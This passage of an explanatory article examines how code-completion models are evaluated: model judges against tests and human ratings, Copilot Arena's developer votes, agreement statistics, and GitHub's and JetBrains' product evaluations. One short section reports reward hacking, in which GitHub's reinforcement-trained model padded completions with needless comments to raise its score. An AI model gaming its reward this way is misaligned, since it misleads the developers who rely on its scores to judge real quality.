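| Model A | 44% | 16% | 40% | 6.0 |
| Model B | 32% | 68% | 0% | 9.2 |

Model A scores higher on the tests, which give no credit for nearly right code. The judge rates model B much higher, because it gives nearly right completions almost the same score as correct ones but scores useless ones far lower. People might score these completions similarly, so the judge's scores could agree with theirs on almost every item.

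*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) generalizes this result. If answers are only right or wrong, a judge that behaves consistently towards all models provides enough information to rank them. With three or more levels of quality, consistency is no longer enough.

Judges can also favour particular models. Suppose that:

judge's score = human score + bias towards the model + random error

If the three parts are independent, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) of 2.5, 1 and 1.5 points, the correlation between the judge and people on single completions is:

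2.5 ÷ √(2.5² + 1² + 1.5²) = 0.81

This happens to equal the correlation in DevBench, although DevBench reports a rank correlation. Averaging over a model's 9,000 completions removes almost all the random error but none of the bias, so the judge could easily reverse the order of two models that people would rate half a point apart. Yet removing the bias completely would raise the correlation on single completions only to 0.86. Comparing the judge's average with the human average separately for each model is a better check. With 50 completions per model and these figures, random error would leave an uncertainty of about 0.2 points, small enough to reveal a bias of one point.

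In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. The answers came from nine systems, which can be paired in 36 ways. The rankings by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the order from users' votes for 34 of those 36 pairs, but GPT-6 Luna's matched for only 21, when guessing would give 18. All five judges had low agreement with users on single answers, even the two that ranked the systems well. In DevBench, by contrast, agreement with people on single items was high.

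Han and Kim also cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that bias can make a ranking wrong even when a judge is accurate on most items. This happened in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems in which model judges ranked all the systems built on language models above a group of systems that human judges had placed higher.

It isn't clear that bias explains Mistral's lead in DevBench. All five of Han and Kim's judges rated Mistral's systems lower than users did, so there is no sign of a general preference for Mistral. DevBench checked whether models did better on tasks written by a model from the same company and found no significant effect. But that check used pass rates, so it can't rule out a preference in the judge's scores.

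### Why GPT-5.5 may have scored so low

A three-point gap is large. One possible reason, suggested by the invented example, is that GPT-5.5 produced many useless completions as well as many correct ones.

The set-up could have caused this. The researchers limited output to 800 tokens and left reasoning models at their default settings. These models work through a problem before answering by generating what OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls reasoning tokens. If those tokens count towards the limit, a model can use all 800 before it writes any code.

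Users have reported this problem with GPT-5.4, and two of DevBench's nine models belong to that family. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, one user reports asking for an answer of about 500 tokens. With limits of 300, 400 or 500 tokens, the user was charged for reasoning and received no text.

If GPT-5.5's empty completions scored 0 and its others averaged 9.2, like Mistral's, about a third of its completions would be empty, and it would have passed about 65% of the tasks on which it wrote something. This is only a guess, and the judge may simply have disliked GPT-5.5's code. Counting the empty completions would be an easy way to check. If the guess is right, the low score would still be fair, because an empty suggestion is useless to a developer, but the cause would be the token limit rather than the model's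 ability to write code.

The limit is a less likely explanation for the C# results, because it would affect other languages too. In the earlier version, the TypeScript references were more than twice as long as the C# ones, so the limit should affect TypeScript more.

*DevBench*'s conference abstract describes the disagreement as a tension between helpfulness and correctness that matters for developers' trust. That may be true, but the models' average scores aren't enough to show it yet, because lost or empty completions could account for some of the differences.

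### One Java task, two working answers

One task is to write the body of a Java function called `slugify`, which turns a title into text suitable for a web address. According to comments in the prefix, the function should use lower case, replace other characters with hyphens, and add hyphens where a capital follows a small letter or where letters meet digits. So `helloWorld` becomes `hello-world`, and `item3pack` becomes `item-3-pack`.

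The reference goes through the text one character at a time, comparing each with the one before it, and builds the result as it goes. DeepSeek V4 Pro converted the text to lower case and made five search-and-replace passes over it, including this one:

```java
s = s.replaceAll("[^a-z0-9]+", "-");
```

The two versions have a cosine similarity of only 0.124, but DeepSeek's version passes all the tests.

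The paper treats the two as functionally equivalent, but they differ on accented letters. The reference uses Java's built-in test for letters, which accepts `é`, so it leaves `café` unchanged. DeepSeek's version replaces everything outside `a` to `z` and `0` to `9`, and returns `caf`. The comments don't make clear which is right, and the printed checks contain no accented letters. The similarity score is low mostly because the two use different methods, so it doesn't reveal this difference.

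Another task shows how a completion can resemble a working one and still fail. It asks for a JavaScript function that compares two values, including arrays and objects. All five of GPT-5.5's samples passed but only one of DeepSeek's did, although their code had almost the same structure. GPT-5.5 checked whether either value was an array, while DeepSeek's failing code checked whether both were, so it treated an empty array and an empty object as equal.

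### Tests for things the code doesn't say

The hidden assertions can also reject reasonable code. In a TypeScript banking task, the reference reports a failed transfer by setting `status` to `'failed'` and putting the cause in a separate `reason` field. Every model except Claude Opus 4.7 put the cause, such as `'daily_limit_exceeded'`, in `status`. According to the paper, the type definition allows only `'completed'` or `'failed'`, and these models failed to read it.

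But in the printed code, `status` can be any text, and a visible check expects `'success'`, which that definition would forbid. The comments list the causes but don't specify which field they belong in. The optional `reason` field is a hint, but if the assertions require `'failed'`, they penalise eight of nine models for a detail missing from the visible code. SWE-bench Verified had the same kind of flaw.

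A second TypeScript task asks for a function that passes a value through a series of steps. Opus wrote a version that requires at least one step, which fits both uses in the suffix. A hidden assertion calls the function with no steps, so the program doesn't compile. Such cases result from the instruction to test an edge case that the comments don't mention. When a model judge approves these completions, its verdict may be more reasonable than the test result.

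The researchers acknowledge that their assertions can miss bugs, and argue that reporting three scores helps compensate for the weaknesses of each. The judge and the tests complement each other best because they tend to make different errors. Similarity adds less, because a low score can come from a bug, a different method or a lost file.

Comments are the clearest case for a judge. In an example from the earlier version, the model has to fill in a documentation comment above a C++ class. The compiler ignores comments, so a completely false description or an empty completion would pass. Similarity metrics would penalise an accurate description that is worded differently from the reference. Only a person or a model judge that compares the comment with the class can tell whether it is correct.

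## Copilot Arena: do model judges choose what developers chose?

The annotators who checked DevBench's judge scored completions for programs they weren't writing. A developer at work knows what the code is for and has to use the result. Developers' choices are also cheaper to collect than ratings. In a survey that He and colleagues cite, 84% of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because it takes time, money and specialised knowledge.

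*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free Visual Studio Code extension that records which of two code completions developers choose. When the developer pauses, the extension sends the code around the cursor to two different models, waits for both completions, and shows them one above the other in random order. Tab inserts the upper completion and Shift+Tab the lower one, and the extension counts the insertion as a vote for the model that wrote it. Developers who like neither can keep typing.

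In three months, Copilot Arena served more than 4.5 million suggestions, and 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models. Fewer than one in a hundred suggestions led to a vote. The votes therefore show which completion a developer preferred when at least one was worth inserting, but not how often both were useless.

Chat models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often broke the format at first, for example by repeating code that was already in the file. Chi and colleagues told the models to repeat a little of the prefix and suffix, then removed the overlap. On the HumanEval-Infilling tasks with random gaps, this raised Claude's pass rate from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 7.4% to 49%.

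To rank the models, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength β chosen to fit the votes:

P(model i beats model j) = e^βᵢ ÷ (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

A lead of 0.5 in strength means winning about 62% of the votes. The resulting ranking had a correlation of at most 0.1 with each of three benchmarks that score code automatically, and 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. Each comparison included at most ten models, so these correlations are imprecise.

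### The pull of the first completion

Developers chose the upper completion 86% of the time. Because the order was random, this habit doesn't favour any one model, but it pulls win rates towards 50%. If some developers always took the upper completion and the rest chose on merit, the second group's votes would split evenly between the two positions. The first group would then have to cast 72% of the votes, since 72% plus half of the remaining 28% is 86%. A model that won 75% of the votes cast on merit would win only 57% overall.

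Developers took a median of six seconds to accept the upper completion and nine seconds to accept the lower one. Chi and colleagues doubt that choosing the upper one was automatic, because six seconds passed first. But that is enough time to read one short completion, find it acceptable and insert it without reading the other.

### What the 13 judges chose

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested model judges against these votes in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. They used a method called TRACE to measure how often a judge prefers the completion the developer inserted, and to look for reasons when the judge and developer disagree. They applied it to about 500 pairs of code completions, and to similar sets of chat answers and requested edits.

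They kept only votes for the second completion, because a developer who took the first might never have looked at the second. The remaining choices are more likely to be deliberate, but they may also be easier to predict, since a developer who passes over the first completion probably has a reason.

The 13 judges included general-purpose models, models trained specifically to judge, and two reward models, which learn from human preferences to give answers a numerical score. The first two groups received a prompt containing the prefix, the suffix and both completions. Their task was to pick the better completion, considering "relevance, accuracy, and style", rather than to guess which one the developer had chosen.

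Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The paper reports two accuracies, which are consistent with the same counts. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the developer's completion in both orders for 278 of the 500 pairs, or 55.6%. It made the same choice in both orders for 408 pairs, and 278 is 68.1% of those. The other columns below are calculated from the two published figures, assuming the judge changed its choice on all the remaining pairs and gave no invalid answers.

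| Judge | Right in both orders % | Same choice in both orders % | Right when consistent % | Average over both orders % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6 | 81.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5 | 54.2 | 86.4 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.0 | 62.4 | 65.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6 | 71.8 | 53.8 | 52.7 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 29.6 | 55.2 | 53.6 | 52.0 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 60.8 | 100 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
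| Tossing a coin each time | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Chance level differs between the columns. A judge that chooses at random each time is right in both orders for a quarter of pairs, wrong in both for a quarter, and inconsistent for the other half. It scores 25% in the first column, and 50% once inconsistent pairs are excluded. A judge that always picks the upper completion scores 0% in the first column. A judge with arbitrary but fixed preferences scores 50%. This is the right baseline for a reward model that scores each completion separately, because swapping the two can't change its choice.

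GPT-4o's 38.6% therefore doesn't mean it did worse than guessing. The paper's statement that the best judges are only 6 to 18 points above chance refers to the consistent verdicts, where chance is 50%. That column also makes judges look better than they are, because it leaves out the pairs on which they were least sure. In the last column, which scores all the judges the same way, Claude Sonnet 4 ranks ahead of the reward model.

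### A suspicious 100%

The reward model's 60.8% is probably too high. An appendix reports that the model was right 54.6% of the time when the code fit within its input limit, and 100% of the time when the researchers had to cut the input. Given the overall score, these percentages correspond to 236 of 432 pairs and 68 of 68.

A judge this close to guessing would not get 68 incomplete cases in a row right on merit. The cut may have removed the completions themselves. The model would then have received identical inputs and given them identical scores, so a tie-breaking rule would have decided each case. A rule that always picks the second completion would be right every time, because the second is always the developer's choice in this dataset. The paper describes a rule that picks the first, so this explanation only works if the program differs from that description.

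On the pairs that fitted, the 95% confidence interval for the small model's accuracy runs from about 50% to 59%, so there is little evidence that the model predicts developers' choices better than chance.

### How well people predict the same choices

Human annotators chose the same completion as the developer in 25 of 30 pairs, or 83.3%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 66% to 93%. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rate of 68.1% on consistent verdicts falls inside that interval, and its average of 64.8% falls just below it.

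Mittal and colleagues put the human lead over the best model at 22.5 points. They got this by subtracting the reward model's doubtful 60.8% on all the pairs from a human result on only 30 of them. The human lead over Claude's average is 18.5 points. A fair comparison would use the model judges' accuracy on the same 30 pairs.

The human figure is also a majority vote. If three annotators voted, each would need to match the developer only 74% of the time for the majority to match 83%, assuming independent mistakes:

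0.74³ + 3 × 0.74² × 0.26 = 0.83

So people probably predict these choices better than the judges, but a single person's advantage could be modest. The annotators' majority vote matched the user's choice 70.0% of the time on chat answers and 66.7% on edits. The interval for edits includes 50%, so the 30 examples are too few to show that the annotators did better than guessing.

### Finding out what the judges value

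To explain the disagreements, TRACE builds a list of criteria and estimates how much weight developers and judges give to each:

1. GPT-4o reads 90 pairs in small batches and describes how the answers differ. Three engineers also explain their own preferences on 30 pairs. A language model merges both sets of remarks into a list, which has ten criteria for code completion.
2. GPT-5.1 compares each pair on each criterion and records 1 if the second completion is better, −1 if the first is, and 0 if they are equal. It does this in both orders, and an inconsistent answer becomes 0.
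3. A logistic regression finds the weights that best reproduce the developers' choices from these scores. A separate regression does the same for each judge.

The regression has the form:

log(odds of choosing the second completion) = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

Each s is a score from step 2, and each β is the weight of that criterion. Mittal and colleagues then subtract the developers' weight from the judge's.

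For completions, judges gave more weight to "functional and logical alignment" and less to "explicitness and clarity" than developers did. For example, `user_count = len(users)` is more explicit and clear than `uc = len(u)`. GPT-5's weight for function was 0.574 higher than the developers', so an advantage in function multiplied GPT-5's odds of choosing a completion by about 1.8 times as much as it multiplied the developers' odds (e^0.574 ≈ 1.8).

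In one example, a function counts, for each day, how many days in a row a share price has stayed at or below its current level. One completion handles every day inside a loop. The other sets the first day's answer separately, with `out[0] = 1`, and starts the loop on the second day. The developer inserted the completion that sets the first day separately, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred the other.

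GPT-5.1 scored the developer's choice higher on clarity but lower on function because the special case departs from the minimal pattern, which is largely a matter of style. The function score is one language model's impression of the logic, and no test confirmed it, so the judges' apparent emphasis on function may partly reflect a bias toward compact code.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Of the 130 comparisons for completions (13 judges on ten criteria), 16 were significant, but about six or seven would be significant by chance if each had a 5% false-positive rate. The gaps in function and clarity are more convincing because they occur in several judges and always in the same direction. But all the judges are compared with the same estimate of the developers' weights, so an error in that estimate would shift every comparison the same way. Claude Sonnet 4, the most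 accurate judge, had no significant gap on any completion criterion.

Even a real gap between the judge's choices and the developers' may not be the judge's mistake. Developers took about nine seconds to choose, which is enough time to notice a clear variable name but often not enough to trace a loop. When a judge rejects the inserted completion because of a bug, it may have correctly identified a problem the developer missed.

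### One set of ratings, eight agreement figures

Other studies report much higher agreement between judges and people, partly because they measure it differently. Suppose a person and a judge score eight completions from 1 to 5:

| Completion | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

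These scores give the following results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical scores | 50% |
| Kappa for identical scores | 0.36 |
| Linear correlation | 0.91 |
| Scores within one point | 100% |
| Kappa when one point of difference is allowed | 1.00 |
| Same verdict, if 4 or more means "acceptable" | 88% |
| Same order, for pairs the person scored one point apart | 67% |
| Same order, for pairs the person scored further apart | 100% |

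Kappa is low because the judge and the person agree on 50% of the completions but would agree on 22% by chance, given how often each uses each score. This makes kappa (0.50 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.22) = 0.36. Correlation is high because the judge ranks the completions in mostly the same order as the person, even though its scores are half a point higher on average.

The last two rows matter most for comparing completions. The judge orders all 13 clearly different pairs correctly, but only 8 of the 12 close ones. It gives both completions the same score in the other four. The accuracy a study reports for the judge would therefore depend on how close its chosen pairs are.

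Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, show how much the permitted difference matters with real ratings. One person and three older judges scored answers to 200 coding problems for qualities such as readability and style, on a ten-point scale. The researchers calculated kappa while counting scores as equal if they were within one, two or three points:

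| Judge | Within 1 point | Within 2 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Widening the allowance to three points moves Claude 3 Haiku's agreement from poor to fairly good, although its scores stay the same. That allowance counts a 4 and a 7 as agreement. Two raters picking scores from 1 to 10 at random would be within three points of each other 58% of the time, so GPT-3.5's 85% raw agreement at that setting is less impressive than it sounds. The wider allowance also hides most of the difference between the judges. With only one human rater, we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first any better than the models did.

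### Why 0.81, 98% and 65% can all be right

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, report one of the highest correlations between model and human scores. They had twelve code models translate programs between languages, write functions and summarise code, and collected 150 answers for each task. Two people scored every answer from 1 to 5. The best judge, GPT-4o scoring answers in batches over five rounds, had a correlation of 0.81 with the average human score for translations, compared with 0.34 for the best text-similarity metric.

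| Study | What the judge decides | Human standard | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C3-Bench* | Does working code follow an instruction? | Senior Python developers | 98% raw agreement |
| DevBench | How relevant and helpful is a completion? | Average of three annotators | 0.81 rank correlation |
| Wang and colleagues | How good is a translated program? | Average of two raters | 0.81 linear correlation |
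| Mittal and colleagues | Which of two completions is better? | One developer's choice | 65% of pairs |

Some of the distance between 0.81 and 65% is a difference of units. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation r means that judge and person put this share of random pairs in the same order:

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to about 80% of pairs, so the gap is between 80% and Claude Sonnet 4's 65%. Expressed as correlations, the gap is between 0.81 and about 0.45.

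Another part comes from what the judge has to decide. In *C3-Bench*, the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sees only code that has already passed its tests and checks whether it follows an instruction, such as a requirement to use a particular algorithm. Because the instruction states what to look for, there is usually a definite answer. Interpreting the 98% agreement still requires a kappa. If half of the completions follow their instruction, 98% agreement means a kappa of 0.96. If 95% of them do, a judge that always answers "yes" agrees with people 95% of the time, and 98% agreement means a kappa of about 0.79.

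A translation also has a definite standard, because the original program determines what the new one must do. Results for the other two tasks show what happens when the standard is looser:

| Task | Correlation between the two people | Best judge's correlation with their average |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Writing a function | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Summarising code | 0.74 | 0.26 |

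People agreed with each other a little less on summaries, but the judges' agreement with people fell much more, so disagreement among people can't explain the drop. The judges often rewarded long, step-by-step explanations when the task called for a short summary. GPT-4o gave one such summary 5 out of 5, while the human average was 2.75. Mittal and colleagues found the same preference in chat, where judges valued explanations of code more than users did.

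Of the three tasks, function writing is the most like code completion, and on it the judges did little better than simpler methods. The best judge scored 0.69, while the similarity metric METEOR scored 0.66. Wang and colleagues suggest that these functions mainly had to call a project's own code correctly, which a judge can't check without seeing that code but which can be partly checked by comparison with the reference.

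Which answers are judged also matters, as it did in DevBench's check of its judge. The translations came from models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters and probably varied widely in quality. Developers using Copilot Arena chose between pairs of completions from ten strong models and voted only when at least one was worth inserting, so the two were more likely to be close in quality.

Wang and colleagues also asked their judges to compare pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. On translations, the judge with the 0.81 correlation gave the right verdict on 65% of pairs, while guessing among the three verdicts gives 33%. About a third of the pairs counted as ties because their human scores were less than half a point apart. When the order of the two answers was swapped, the judge reached the same verdict only 21% of the time. So a judge can score individual answers well and still be unreliable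 at comparing them.

### One person or an average

Averaging human scores raises the agreement because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the two raters are equally close to the judge and spread their scores equally, the judge's correlation with one of them is:

correlation with the average × √((1 + correlation between the raters) ÷ 2)

For translation this gives 0.81 × √(1.86 ÷ 2) = 0.78. The two people had a correlation of 0.86 with each other, so the judge comes close to replacing one of them. For writing functions the judge falls much further short, at 0.65 compared with 0.80 between the two people.

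Each vote in Copilot Arena comes from a single developer. Suppose 75% of developers would insert completion A in a certain place and 25% would insert B. A judge that knew this would choose A and match a randomly chosen developer 75% of the time. Two randomly chosen developers would match each other 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If most pairs were like this one, Claude Sonnet 4's 65% would be near the level of another developer. The annotators' 83% suggests that many pairs are clearer than this one, but 30 pairs are too few to be sure.

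Developers can differ a great deal over style. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 experts compare 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem but differ in one respect: comments, division into functions, readability or computational complexity. Three experts rated each pair on a scale from 0, a strong preference for the first snippet, to 5, a strong preference for the second. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 points for ratings picked at random.

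Some models appear to agree with the experts better than the experts agree with each other, but the models are compared with the experts' average, which is easier to match than one person's rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings were 1.49 points from that average, and the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B's were 1.25 points from it. If three experts answer 0, 3 and 5, they differ from each other by 3.3 points on average, while a model that answers 3 is only 0.3 points from their mean.

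This study also includes models newer than TRACE's judges. Mokhova and colleagues asked models to pick one of two options, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-5 mini picked the same option again in 63% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, while random choice would give 50%. In TRACE, GPT-5 mini was consistent on 83% of the completion pairs. The prompts differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that position has more influence when both options are acceptable and little else distinguishes them.

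None of these newer results involves code that a developer was choosing for a real file, so they don't show whether current models predict such choices better than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Testing a current model on TRACE's completion pairs would take only about 1,000 verdicts. Also showing each pair to several developers would reveal how much of the remaining disagreement any judge could remove.

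## How GitHub and JetBrains evaluate completions in their products

Companies that sell completion tools can see whether developers use the completions in their own work, which no benchmark records. They still evaluate models with tests, similarity scores and model judges first, because a bad model wastes the time of all the developers who try it.

### GitHub's four stages

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a custom model for Copilot, the company's coding assistant. GitHub evaluates such models in four stages:

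1. A program accepts the model's suggestions in internal and public repositories with thorough tests, then builds each project and runs the tests. This can catch errors such as `dataet` where the variable is called `dataset`.
2. A separate language model scores the completions for quality (valid syntax, matching style, no duplicated code), relevance (no invented or unnecessary code) and helpfulness (less manual work, no outdated functions).
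3. Developers at GitHub and its partners try the model in their daily work and comment on readability, trust and "taste". Experts in particular programming languages also help improve the completions.
4. In A/B tests, different groups of users get different versions, and GitHub compares what they do. It releases a model only if the improvements are statistically significant.

GitHub added the judge because test results "are not always aligned with developer preferences". For example, a completion that calls an outdated function may pass every test, but a developer who knows the newer function will reject it.

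In an earlier account of how it tests models, GitHub says it runs more than 4,000 offline tests and deliberately breaks about 100 repositories to see whether a model can make the failing tests pass again. Starting from a failing test avoids a problem with ExecRepoBench, which has gaps that no test covers. GitHub also regularly checks the verdicts of the model that judges Copilot's chat answers.

The new completion model raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Retained characters are those that stay in the code after the developer accepts a suggestion. The percentages are presumably relative, so an acceptance rate of 30% would become 33.6%, not 42%. If developers saw the same number of suggestions from both models, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more characters in the code on average (1.20 ÷ 1.12 = 1.07).

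The new model also has 35% lower latency, and speed alone can change how many suggestions developers see. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich et al., 2026) reports that only 31% of the completions generated at JetBrains appear on screen, partly because the developer has often typed something else by the time a completion is ready. GitHub's A/B test therefore measures the combined effect of better code and faster delivery.

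### Why a higher acceptance rate can mislead

GitHub originally designed Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. It later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. Here are two invented models:

| | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Characters per accepted suggestion | Total characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
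| Model A | 100 | 40 | 40% | 10 | 400 |
| Model B | 100 | 30 | 30% | 40 | 1,200 |

Model A has the higher acceptance rate, but model B writes three times as much of the code.

A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the code editor Cursor trains its model to do this. In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

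0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Suppose its suggestions have a 50% chance of acceptance at 40 places in the code and a 10% chance at 60 others. If it shows all 100, developers accept 26. If it shows only the first 40, they accept 20, and the acceptance rate rises from 26% to 50% even though the model writes the same code.

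Cursor and GitHub have both reported changes in how many suggestions they show and how often developers accept them. GitHub's figures are for next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature that proposes changes to existing code as well as additions. The last column multiplies the two changes, assuming that both are relative and that developers had the same number of opportunities for suggestions.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
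|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

Only GitHub's April release clearly increased the number of suggestions that developers accepted. The other releases may still have been improvements, because developers got about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions. In GitHub's November release, the rate at which developers hid suggestions also fell by 25.6%.

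De Moor and colleagues tested filtering directly. They trained a small classifier to predict which completions developers would reject, then hid those completions from some users. With the same language model, the acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that users wrote with completion fell by 10% to 14%, but these falls were not statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group.

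A larger test with 3,511 Kotlin users gives better evidence of the trade-off. Both groups had the filter, and one also had a classifier that decided whether to generate a completion. With the classifier, the acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the share of completed code fell by 2.4%. Both changes were significant.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied a similar filter in *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), using data from 535 programmers. They warn that using acceptance as the reward when deciding which suggestions to show can lower the quality of the suggestions.

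### Counting characters has the opposite weakness

Counting retained characters gives more credit for longer suggestions and none for code the developer soon deletes. But it also rewards wordiness. A developer who keeps the loop version of `positives` adds almost three times as much to the score as one who keeps the list comprehension, even though the two behave the same. The buggy `>= 0` version would also count in full if nobody noticed the bug.

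GitHub used reinforcement learning to reward completions for quality, relevance and helpfulness, but an early version of the model learned to write longer completions with too many comments. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend. The build-and-test runs could not have caught the problem, because comments don't affect test results. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

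The three training criteria have the same names as the judge's evaluation criteria. If their content is also the same, a high score from the judge partly shows that the training worked as designed, and training and evaluation could both miss the same fault. The developer trials and A/B tests are more independent checks.

Some evidence supports using acceptance rate. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared GitHub Copilot usage data with developers' own reports of their productivity. Acceptance rate correlated better with those reports than did measures of how much accepted code developers kept. This surprised the researchers, but they reasoned that "coding is not typing" and that a suggestion can help even if the developer rewrites it.

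However, developers can misjudge their own productivity. De Moor and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers using early-2025 AI tools believed they were about 20% faster but took about 20% longer.

### How JetBrains screened Mellum

JetBrains developed Mellum, a family of completion models with 4 billion parameters, for its code editors. *Worth Accepting*, a first-person account by the project's head of evaluation, reports that the team used offline evaluation to reject bad configurations and let real users choose among the good ones. A configuration includes the model, how the editor collects code from the project, and the rules for ending a completion.

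JetBrains ran every checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training, through a private benchmark called JetComplete, which scored completions by exact match, a version of chrF and the company's own KK score. The team then used a model judge to compare pairs of completions from different configurations, and ranked the configurations with the Bradley-Terry method, which Copilot Arena also uses. Next, they ran the model inside the editors and found a mistake in the format of its requests that they had missed in every earlier stage. They ran A/B tests last, and each took weeks.

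Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025), in *Mellum*, explain the KK score. A program reads the completion from the top and checks whether each line closely resembles any line of the reference, using a relaxed edit distance. It stops at the first line that doesn't:

KK score = matching lines before the first mismatch ÷ lines in the completion

If the first two of four lines match and the third doesn't, the score is 0.5, even if the fourth matches. The idea is that a developer reads from the top and stops when the quality drops.

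JetBrains also had people rate the usefulness of completions and measured how well each score agreed with them. The results, as Cohen's kappa, were:

| Score | Multi-line completions | Single-line completions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Model judge | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| KK score | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The KK score did better than the judge on longer completions and equally well on single lines, and it costs far less to run. But Pavlichenko and colleagues don't report how many completions or raters they used. The score also has the basic weakness of edit distance. The `>= 0` version of `positives` would almost certainly pass, and the `filter` version would probably fail.

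### The base model and the preference-tuned model

JetBrains trained Mellum in three stages. The base model learned from a large collection of code and some ordinary text. Fine-tuning then taught it to fill realistic gaps, such as a loop body, using code from the rest of the project. In the last stage, direct preference optimisation, it learned from pairs of completions for the same gap, one of which a model judge had scored higher than the other.

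*Worth Accepting* reports that the base model scored highest on RepoBench-C, a public benchmark of next-line completion, while the preference-tuned model won most of the pairwise comparisons. These are the published scores for the multilingual models:

| Model | RepoBench-C: exact match % | RepoBench-C: edit similarity | JetComplete: exact match % | JetComplete: KK score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.5 | 67.4 | 17.6 | 0.48 |
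| Fine-tuned | 28.5 | 65.1 | 30.4 | 0.63 |
| Preference-tuned | 24.4 | 57.7 | 42.7 | 0.69 |

The base Mellum model beat the preference-tuned one on RepoBench-C, but the fine-tuned version had a slightly higher exact match than the base model, and a version fine-tuned only on Python was slightly better than the base model on both scores. The paper doesn't report pairwise results, so the size of the preference-tuned model's lead in pairwise comparisons is unknown.

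On JetComplete the order is reversed, even though both benchmarks use exact match. As in the Code2LoRA results, the main reason is probably a difference in trimming. RepoBench-C ignores everything after the first generated line, while JetComplete compares the whole completion. The base model wrote about 16 lines on average and the fine-tuned model wrote 7 or 8. Preference tuning brought the length even closer to that of the reference.

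Qwen2.5-Coder models show the same effect. Between the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, exact match rose from 29.4% to 36.4% on RepoBench-C but fell from 8.5% to 3.2% on JetComplete. Pavlichenko and colleagues suspect that the larger models write past the end of the gap. JetBrains' editors cut suggestions off at the end of a block, so users might never see some of the extra text, but generating it still takes time.

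Better stopping explains why preference tuning didn't raise the RepoBench-C score, but not why the score fell. The model may have written correct lines differently from the original programmers, or its first lines may have become worse. RepoBench-C doesn't run the code, so its score doesn't show which explanation is right. On the two public benchmarks that run tests, preference tuning lowered the pass rate slightly, from 55.9% to 53.8% on HumanEval-Infilling and from 52.9% to 52.2% on SAFIM.

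The pairwise wins also warrant some caution, because a model judge chose the examples for preference tuning and a model judge later compared the results. If the two judges favored similar completions, the tuned model had an advantage that might not reflect developers' preferences. JetBrains hasn't published an A/B test between the base and preference-tuned models, which would show whether developers also prefer the tuned one.

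### What JetBrains' users did

JetBrains' published user data instead compare Mellum, which runs in the cloud, with a model about 40 times smaller that runs on the developer's computer. Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues (2024), in *Full Line Code Completion*, describe the local tool and its main measure, the ratio of completed code. This is the number of characters inserted by any kind of completion divided by all the characters written. Some of the results are:

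| Language | Completed code, local % | Completed code, cloud % | Acceptance rate, local % | Acceptance rate, cloud % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25 | 39 | 26 | 34 |
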